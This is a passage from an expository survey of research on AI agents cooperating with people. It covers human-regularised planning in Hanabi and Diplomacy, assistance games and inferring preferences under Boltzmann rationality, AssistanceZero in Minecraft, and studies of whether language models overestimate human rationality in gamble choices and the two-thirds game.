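3. During play, the agent searches ahead but stays close to its trained policy unless the search finds a serious mistake.

The penalty in the second step discourages the agent from exploiting its training partner's quirks, for instance with an odd move that makes the clone play better but means nothing to a person. Hu and colleagues suspected that their comparison agent, an ordinary best response to the clone, was doing this. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone, while the clone averaged only 19.72 with a copy of itself.

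In the first test, 56 people of varied ability each played one game with an unknown human expert, one with the ordinary clone-trained agent and one with piKL3. A team that lost all its lives scored zero. The table shows average scores by participants' self-rated ability. The first row includes two newcomers.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the clone-trained agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
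| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both programs did better than the human experts overall, but these leads are uncertain because the standard errors are about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Hu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two programs.

Hu and colleagues expected piKL3 to have an advantage with strong players, so they then asked experts to play up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. The experts averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the clone-trained agent ($p = .097$). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 32 per cent of games with piKL3 and 23 per cent with the other agent ($p = .058$). Both results favour piKL3, but neither meets the usual .05 threshold for significance. The researchers didn't have the resources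 to test the three steps separately, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

### Whose play the agent learns

Human-regularised planning assumes that a partner resembles the people whose games were recorded, rather than the agent itself. This assumption can fail with expert players, as in Hanabi, where the experts scored higher with one another than with piKL3. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions, and that most of them play on sites other than BoardGameArena, the only source of training data.

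The anchor affects unusual moves most. In the example with two orders, an agent with $\lambda = 0.01$ attacks 97 per cent of the time if one person in five would. If only one person in a thousand would, it attacks 13 per cent of the time, even though the attack is worth just as much. The anchor protects the agent from moves that look good only because its estimates are wrong, but it also makes the agent slow to use a good convention that the recorded players didn't have.

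The method also requires far more human games than most activities can supply. Hu and colleagues call this its main limitation and suggest adapting the anchor to each person over repeated games. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues still saw a pressing need for methods that use limited human data well. Their own Hanabi proxies rely on a similar penalty for deviating from human play.

Work on Diplomacy has since turned to language models. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, plays the full game and negotiates with people in writing. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to make strategic decisions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model in the full game. The model is prompted to classify each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and to record which agreed moves it intends to carry out. It doesn't see the full record of messages when it writes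 its orders, so it relies on this summary for what the other players have promised.

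## Inferring a person's goals while assuming they choose well

In Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy, every agent knows the scoring rules. A household robot or a writing assistant usually doesn't know exactly what its user wants and has to infer it, largely from what the user does. Someone who picks up the decaf probably wants decaf, but they may have reached for the wrong jar. A machine that assumes people choose well may treat that mistake as a preference and bring them decaf from then on.

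### A reward that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a common-payoff game, which later researchers call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and their shared reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

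An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from behaviour by assuming the person does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a person who wants the machine to learn should sometimes choose actions that would not be best if nobody were watching. In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

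Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. A person who ignores the machine makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine can infer only that staples are worth more than paperclips, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. More generally, making two paperclips yields a total of $2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta$, and making one of each yields $1 + 50 = 51$. The person should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person who ignored the machine would have reason to make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

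The demonstration works only if both players read it the same way. A machine might have learned the reverse code, in which two staples are a request for paperclips. With $\theta = 0.9$, a pair that shares the ordinary code earns 82.8, and a pair that shares the reverse code earns 81.2, so the reverse code does little harm once both players know it. But if the person uses the ordinary code and the machine uses the reverse one, the pair earns 10.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the best pair of policies as if a designer could program both players. They acknowledged that nobody can program the person and left the coordination problem to future work.

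Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 Overcooked study, argued that year that a useful assistant built this way must both learn what a person wants and fit its own actions around the person's. Most researchers had worked only on the first problem, known as preference learning. The Overcooked study isolated the second by giving the agent the goal. Shah thought that deep reinforcement learning could hardly solve both at once.

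### How much one choice reveals

To learn from a choice, the machine needs to know how likely the person was to make it under each possible goal. The standard model, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of choosing option $a$ as

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b;\theta)}}.$$

Here $Q(a;\theta)$ is how good option $a$ is for a person with preferences $\theta$, and $\beta$ is how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Most applications use a single number for $\beta$, but Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting it vary from one situation to another, since people find some tasks harder than others.

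Suppose option A is either 1 better or 1 worse than option B for some person, and the machine considers the two cases equally likely. The person picks A. They would do this with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 1)$ if A is better and $1/(e^\beta + 1)$ if it is worse, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A is better} \mid \text{picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}.$$

A machine that assumes the person's rationality is 5 assigns a 99.3 per cent probability to A being better. If the person's true rationality is 1, the probability should be only 73.1 per cent. The machine then has a more than one in four chance of being wrong, but estimates that chance at less than one in a hundred.

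This overconfidence doesn't change which option looks better, but it can stop the machine from asking. Suppose the machine now has to fetch A or B for the person, with a loss of 1 for fetching the worse one and 0.1 for asking first. If it assumes a rationality of 5, it calculates an expected loss of 0.007 from not asking, so it doesn't ask. The true expected loss is 0.269, so asking would have reduced it by about 0.17.

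Watching more choices can fix some of this. A person with a rationality of 5 would choose the worse option less than once in a hundred times, so if someone picks A six times and B four times, that is strong evidence that the machine has set $\beta$ too high. But if someone makes the same mistake every time, for instance because they misread a label, their choices look consistent. After ten choices of A, even a machine that assumes a rationality of 1 gives a probability of more than 99.99 per cent that A is better.

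Assuming too little rationality also does harm, because the machine then learns too little from the person's behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating a navigation task to a machine, and varied how rational the machine assumed the person to be. The machine later did best when it had assumed an intermediate level of rationality. It learned nothing when the assumed level was very low, and when the level was very high, it predicted the same path for many different goals, so the demonstrator could not show which goal she had.

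Errors can even be informative to a machine that models them correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a walker who is near a hole and has two possible rewards. A rational walker avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the machine learns nothing about the walker's preferences. An over-optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the machine which one it is. They found that wrongly treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational damaged the machine's inferences far more than the biases themselves did.

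### People who teach and people who just act

The person in the paperclip example chose her action partly to inform the machine. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games and reports the same pattern in larger ones. In these solutions, the person teaches, the machine interprets her actions as teaching, and she gets more of what she wants. This seems to be a reason to build machines that expect to be taught.

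Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when such a machine meets someone who isn't teaching. They defined two kinds of person and two kinds of machine:

- A literal person pursues her goal directly.
- A literal machine plays the best response to a literal person.
- A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal machine.
- A pedagogic machine plays the best response to a pedagogic person.

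As in level-k reasoning, each player responds to one who reasons slightly less deeply.

In their example, a machine watches someone walk and has to infer whether people are allowed on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

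Suppose the machine starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal machine still assigns this a one-in-three chance, while a pedagogic machine rules it out, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

Some payoffs show what this difference can cost. The machine now has an errand of its own. A shortcut over the grass gains 4 points if the grass is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't. Keeping to the pavement gains nothing, and the machine can ask first for 1 point. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal machine asks, because $\tfrac13 \times 4 - 1$ is more than zero. The pedagogic machine keeps to the pavement without asking. Both cross if they saw the person on the grass. If the grass is allowed half the time, the average payoffs are:

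| | Pedagogic machine | Literal machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal person | 1 | 1.25 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order in every common-payoff game, although some may tie. Let $V$ be the payoff of a pairing. Its first subscript stands for the person and its second for the machine, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}.$$

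The first inequality holds because the pedagogic machine is the best response to the pedagogic person, so no other machine does better with her. The second holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal machine as the literal person does. She needn't teach perfectly, as long as trying to teach doesn't make things worse. The third holds because the literal machine is the best response to the literal person.

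Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. The literal machine also has the better worst case, so it is safer when nobody knows which kind of person it will meet. But it isn't always better on average. In the grass example, the pedagogic machine does better on average when more than a third of the people it meets are teaching.

### A test with real teachers

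To see whether the ranking holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used records that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker moved around small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the worker 2 points when stepped on, so there were eight possible combinations. Some workers earned money only for their own points. The others learned that another person would see their path and use it to navigate a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

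Milli and Dragan then had literal and pedagogic machines infer from each path which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic machine did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal machine did with people who were. But the literal machine was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pedagogic machine with the teachers. That contradicts the first inequality, so the real teachers can't have behaved as the model of a pedagogic person predicts.

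Part of the reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model fitted only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal machine's hardly changed. The pedagogic machine would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified, and these reduced the literal machine's accuracy less.

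A more accurate model of the teachers may not help a machine infer their goals. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but using the mixture did not improve the pedagogic machine's inferences. They explain that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals and still be worse at inferring goals from actions.

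Their proof uses nine invented observations, which we can imagine as nine people making drinks. Three want tea, and two of them open the tea caddy first while the other fills the kettle. Six want coffee, and four of them open the coffee jar first while the other two fill the kettle. The correct model gives a coffee drinker a one-third chance of starting with the kettle, and the wrong model gives two thirds. Both models are right about tea drinkers. The nine observations are four times as likely under the correct model as under the wrong one.

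Now suppose a machine considers tea and coffee equally likely before it sees someone fill the kettle. With the correct model, it remains at even odds. With the wrong one, it puts the chance of coffee at two thirds, which is the true share among the three people who filled the kettle. The wrong model does better only because its error cancels out the error in the machine's starting odds, which should have been two to one for coffee. If the machine had started with the right odds, the correct model would have given the better inference. So improving one of a machine's assumptions about people can make its conclusions worse while another is still wrong.

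### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

All these machines assume something about how well people choose. They might instead learn this from behaviour too, but in the Boltzmann formula the probabilities depend only on the product of a person's rationality and the difference in value between the options. If someone picks A 73.1 per cent of the time, A may be worth 1 more than the other option to a person with a rationality of 1, 0.2 more to a person with a rationality of 5, or 1 less to a person with a rationality of −1, who tends to choose what is bad for them. All three explanations fit equally well, however many such choices the machine observes.

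*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is general. The paper splits a person's behaviour into a reward function, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even a machine that can predict everything the person will ever do can't recover the two parts, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour. A machine that acts on its best guess therefore can't rule out a goal for which its actions fall short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst actions would.

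Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and chooses perfectly.
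- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always makes the worst choice.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because it has to imply the behaviour. The explanation we would accept, such as that someone wants to save money but gives in to temptation, is probably longer, since it must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but offer it only as a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both a person's goals and their planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. A machine that prefers simpler explanations therefore can't tell whether someone is pursuing a goal well or pursuing its opposite badly.

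These results depend on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length, because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a goal, require only short programs.

Asking people which of their choices were mistakes wouldn't settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements about their own values change with details as minor as the order of the questions.

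Yet people routinely judge that someone has made a mistake, and others often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The assumption that people choose well is one of these. It is often false, but a machine with no normative assumptions could learn nothing about anyone's goals by watching them.

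### Learning people's biases

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) looked for assumptions about people that are weak enough to be true but strong enough to be useful. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that assumes the student chose well might infer that the student likes losing sleep to work on papers that end up late.

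Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad as assuming none. The student wrote through the night because they underestimated how long the paper would take. If the machine instead decides that they overvalue short-term pleasures, it may infer that they enjoy doing so and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues therefore had a neural network learn the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions:

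1. The machine knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those until it reproduces the person's behaviour, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts its guess about the person's goals in the other tasks until the predicted behaviour matches.
2. The person is close to optimal. The machine learns the planner and the goals together, but keeps the planner near optimal planning. Laidlaw and Dragan later used a similar starting point to predict people's moves in Overcooked.

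Shah and colleagues programmed agents with various biases to walk around a grid as demonstrators. Some settled for small rewards on the way to large ones, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and others planned only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner gave better inferences than relying on a wrong assumption about the person. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy was much larger than the gain, even when the machine was given some of the goals. They concluded that machines would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

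### When a small error in the model matters

If no model of people will ever be perfect, it matters how quickly a machine's conclusions get worse as its model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model can be disastrous in the worst case, but that the worst case is contrived.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which end they prefer. The machine assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is true with one exception: a person who prefers the low end also greatly overvalues a tiny interval at the very top. They rarely choose a number in that interval because it is so narrow, so the model is almost perfect on average. But if the machine observes only a number from that interval, where the model is wrong, it will infer that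 the person prefers the high end when they actually prefer the low end.

Hong and colleagues also found a condition that rules such cases out. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as $\theta$ rises must not become attractive again as $\theta$ rises further. (The technical name is strong log-concavity.) If $\theta^*$ is the truth and $\tilde\theta$ the machine's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

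$D$ is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the data distinguish between values of $\theta$.

The reason is easiest to see when there is plenty of data. The machine chooses the $\theta$ that makes the data least surprising, and the condition guarantees that average surprise rises by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from this choice. At the true $\theta$, the model's average surprise is $D$ above the lowest that any model could achieve, so it is at most $D$ above the surprise at the machine's choice. The squared distance between the two is therefore at most $2D/c$. Because the bound applies to the squared distance, designers have to cut the model's error $D$ to a quarter to halve the largest error the bound allows in the estimate.

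The condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best choice if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A move up is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of $\theta$, and a slightly different model could move the estimate from one range to the other. A designer who relied on the bound here could get a very wrong answer without any warning.

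In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the machine's conclusions got worse gradually as its model of the person became less accurate. They simulated people moving on a grid who were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, and people still learning to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also recorded ten real Lunar Lander players, who often crashed before reaching the landing pad because they didn't allow enough for gravity, and used the recordings to train a clone that imitated their play. The machine had to infer where the players were trying to land. Its estimate steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players in steps from near-optimal play to the clone.

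This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The clone also took the place of the real players, so the machine's model was always a blend of optimal play and the clone's exact behavior. A designer who tries to improve a model of people may correct one bias but introduce another.

### Helping people build houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, addressed both halves of Shah's problem at once, in a much larger setting than any earlier assistance game. Previous studies had typically used about ten possible goals or fewer. In the new game, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks with more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. Only the person sees the design. Whenever either of them places or removes a block, both gain a point if the building gets closer to the design and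 lose a point if it gets further away.

Standard reinforcement learning failed at this task. Early in training, the assistant doesn't know the design, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and it learns to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments to the training, such assistants built only about 7 per cent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the design from deciding what to do. A neural network takes the game so far as input and predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. With the same simulated person, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the person had to place or remove 158 blocks instead of 200.

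To choose a simulated person for training, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two assumed that people build nearly optimally, and three were clones trained on 18 recorded games by five people. The other three added planning to the clones with piKL, the method from Diplomacy that searches for good moves while staying close to human play. The table shows the two near-optimal models, named for the algorithms that trained them, and the clone and piKL versions that used all the recordings. Lower prediction loss is better.

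| Model of the person | Prediction loss, people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The near-optimal models built much faster than people and predicted people's moves very poorly. The clone predicted people best, but its small errors built up over a game and it fell well behind human players. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all the other models. The models that combined cloning with planning produced the best assistants overall, even though the plain clone predicted people slightly better. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's warning against judging a model of people by its predictions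 alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested their assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. Participants rated the human expert 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, the new assistant 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone (one-sided $p < .05$).

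Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. Nobody had programmed this rule, but the assistant had trained with a simulated person who knew the design and was fairly good at following it, so a removed block was strong evidence that the block was a mistake. With someone who often broke blocks by accident, the same inference would make the assistant tear down good walls.

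The approach needs a realistic simulated person, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed recordings of people playing this game to make one. For conversational assistants, they suggest prompting a language model to play a person with a task to complete, perhaps after training it further on real conversations. The assistant would then learn to expect people to behave as the language model portrays them.

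## Language models predicting people's choices

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a language model as the simulated person, but this only works if the model can accurately predict how people behave. Language models are trained on human writing, much of it about mistakes, regrets and bad bets, so they might not assume that people choose well. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this with choices between gambles.

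### Choices between gambles

A typical problem offers a choice between 5 dollars for certain and a 50 per cent chance of 10 dollars. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options are worth 5 dollars. In a standard model of rational choice, a person takes the option with the higher expected value, but people often choose the lower one. Many buy lottery tickets that are worth less than their price, and also pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back.

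Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems from the public dataset choices13k, each answered by at least 15 people. They gave the problems to five language models from 2024 and asked three questions: which gamble a participant would choose, what share of participants would choose each gamble, and which gamble the model itself would choose as a participant. The results were similar, so the table covers only the first question. It shows how closely the predictions correlate with people's choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

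| Model | With people, answering at once | With people, step by step | With expected value, answering at once | With expected value, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices have a correlation of only 0.48 with the expected-value rule because people follow the rule far more often in some problems than in others. Random slips at a constant rate can't explain the low correlation, because if people took the better gamble 70 per cent of the time in every problem, the correlation would be almost perfect. Predicting people's choices well therefore requires knowing in which problems they follow the rule more often.

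When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their predictions matched people's choices slightly better and the expected-value rule much better. GPT-4o's predictions were almost the same as the rule's. When it predicted monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

By another measure, average squared error, step-by-step reasoning made predictions worse for three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested with and without it. One reason is that a model that reasons first tends to give the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will make the same choice. If 60 per cent of people take the first gamble, a model that always names it predicts the majority's choice correctly but overestimates the share by 40 percentage points. But when the researchers asked the models for the share directly,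 the predictions followed expected value only slightly less closely.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models overestimate how rational people are because editors remove mistakes and fallacies from much of the text used in training. The table points to another possible cause. Models that answered without reasoning first followed expected value less than people do, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. The assumption of rationality appears only when the models reason first, so they may be solving the problem themselves and reporting their solution as the prediction.

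Language models can learn to do better on this task. Liu and colleagues mention that Binz and Schulz trained one further on the same dataset, and it then predicted people's choices about as well as models built for that purpose. Like the clones in Overcooked, it had learned from records of what people did, whereas ordinary text mostly contains what people write about their choices.

### Inferring what someone likes

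Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of inferring preferences from choices. They adapted an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues in which people saw 47 decisions between bags of sweets and ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Taking that sweet over a bag of two others is strong evidence, but taking it when nothing else is on offer is no evidence. In another version, the options were electric shocks. The language models compared the decisions two at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking.

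When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking for sweets correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a model that assumes the chooser is roughly rational. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that model's. For shocks, GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's (0.87) than to the model's (0.74), so GPT-4o may share some of the shortcuts people use when the problem is harder.

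People therefore seem to interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are, and language models do the same. Liu and colleagues think this helps explain why the models seem so human. A simulated person who always chooses sensibly behaves as we expect others to, even if real people don't behave that way. The researchers conclude that developers should treat matching people's expectations and matching their behaviour as separate goals.

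Nobody checked the inferences against what the chooser liked, so the high correlation doesn't show that either ranking was correct. A model could agree with human observers almost perfectly and still make the same mistakes they do.

### The two-thirds game against people

In December 2025, newspapers reported that AI systems overestimate people's rationality. The claim was based on a game won by whoever guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that language models often play "too smart" and lose.

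In the first version of *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues gave five models from 2024 the rules of 16 earlier experiments with people, described the opponents, and collected 50 guesses from each model per experiment. The published version includes newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

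Four of the five models in the first version guessed much lower than people had. But a player who predicted the others perfectly would also guess lower, at two-thirds of the people's average. The table compares the models' average guesses with that winning number, ignoring the model's own small effect on the average. The first row comes from a version that uses half the average instead of two-thirds.

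| Opponents | People's average | Winning number | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (half the average) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 10.3 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 42.1 |
| Students | 36.7 | 24.5 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference | 19.0 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 37.8 |

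In the second row, GPT-4o's average guess is more than 15 points below the people's average but only about 3 points below the winning number. With first-year economics students, three models guessed slightly too high, so if anything they underestimated their opponents. All except Llama clearly overestimated the conference audience. These models seem to have expected game theorists to choose numbers close to the equilibrium of 0, but the audience averaged 19.

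The guesses also may not reflect what the models expected. The prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model may have been role-playing. When Claude faced opponents with low scores on a test of reflective thinking, it wrote that, as someone with a low score, it would go with its first instinct. Such a choice shows how the model imagines that kind of person, but not necessarily how it would play against one.

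Low guesses don't prove that a model has worked out the game either. In the two-player version, where a guess of 0 can't lose, the models' average guesses still ranged from about 10 to 46. Across all 16 experiments, no model used the word "dominant" in more than 4 per cent of its explanations. Game theorists use that word for a choice that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponents do.

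### People, other AIs and "AI models like you"

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran the same game with 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you", and each model made 50 guesses per description.

Twenty-one models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against people. Their typical median guess was 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim calls these models self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above people.

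The guess of 20 is right if people average 30, which is close to the first-year economics students' 29.3 and a little below the 36.7 in Nagel's experiment. It therefore doesn't suggest that these models overestimate people. If anything, the models overestimated AIs. With the "other AI models" prompt, the average guess across all 28 models was 8.6, which makes the winning number about 5.8. Older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which averaged 47, raised the average. Twelve of the 21 models that Kim calls self-aware had a median guess of 0 in this condition, so they mostly played as if every AI would reason all the way to the equilibrium.

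Most of Kim's result can be explained without self-awareness if the models have picked up the common belief that computers are more logical than people. Kim raises this possibility and tries to isolate self-awareness by comparing guesses against "other AI models" with guesses against "AI models like you". But the median guess was the same in both conditions for 13 of the 21 models. Across all 21, the medians fell by an average of only 1.15 points between these two conditions, compared with 15.64 points between people and other AIs. The small drop does seem systematic, since 20 of the 21 models had a lower mean guess against AIs like themselves.

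A belief about AIs in general could also produce that small drop. "Other AI models" might include weak ones that guess high, while "AI models like you" suggests a more uniform group. To draw this conclusion, a model has to count itself among the capable ones. That is a form of self-knowledge, but a much more limited one than the ability to examine its own reasoning.

The game also makes self-awareness hard to detect. A model that could predict its own copies perfectly would choose 0, because 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. But a model that had memorised the textbook answer for rational players would also choose 0. Kim acknowledges that when models already choose 0, any further effect of the words "like you" cannot be measured.

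Kim also defines self-awareness broadly, as the capacity to reason differently about different types of opponent. By that standard, many models would seem to have other kinds of awareness too. In experiments by Alekseenko and colleagues, GPT-4o's average guess fell from 23.7 against first-year students to 5.9 against game theorists, but that doesn't show that it is aware of being a game theorist. A better test would be to have models predict their own choices in a game where the equilibrium doesn't reveal the answer.

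### Results that go the other way

Some language models play as if they underestimate how much other players reason. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Guesses in the two-thirds game generally fell as the models got bigger, but the largest model guessed 44.4 almost every time. That is well above the human average of 36.7. A player who starts from 100 instead of 50 reaches 44.4 after two steps of reasoning.

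The guesses also depended on technical details unrelated to beliefs about people. One of the smaller models guessed 44.5 on average when its weights took up eight bits each, and 0.9 when the researcher compressed them to four. Readers could easily mistake the lower average for deep strategic reasoning.

Teo also compared groups of models with recorded groups of people in a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses. People started by contributing about half their tokens, then cut back by an average of 0.91 tokens per round. Contributions from models of every size rose slightly instead.

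When the prompt stated what others did, the largest model could respond to it. If told that the others contributed one token more on average, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more, much as people do. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed depth of reasoning for each type of game and doesn't revise its expectations as play goes on. The study is a working draft and covers one older family of models, so this may not hold for stronger ones.

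*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveys fifteen comparisons between models and people. Teo proposes that human choices consist of the classical rational answer plus a correction caused by people's limited ability to compute. In this general explanation, language models reproduce the classical answers to famous games without the correction because they have read those answers.

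This fits the two-thirds game but not some of the survey's own evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, probably the best-known game of all, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The classical answer for a single round is therefore never to cooperate. In a study by Brookins and DeBacker, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, so the model was further from the classical answer. Teo took many of the results from abstracts, which seldom include the size of the differences.

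The survey also cites a study by Elif Akata and colleagues, in which language models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in games that require coordination. They did worse than people at Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. Crawford and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty when the two buildings paid them different amounts. As with the two restaurants, a player can't work out where to go just from knowing that the partner is rational.

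### Predicting people and playing with them

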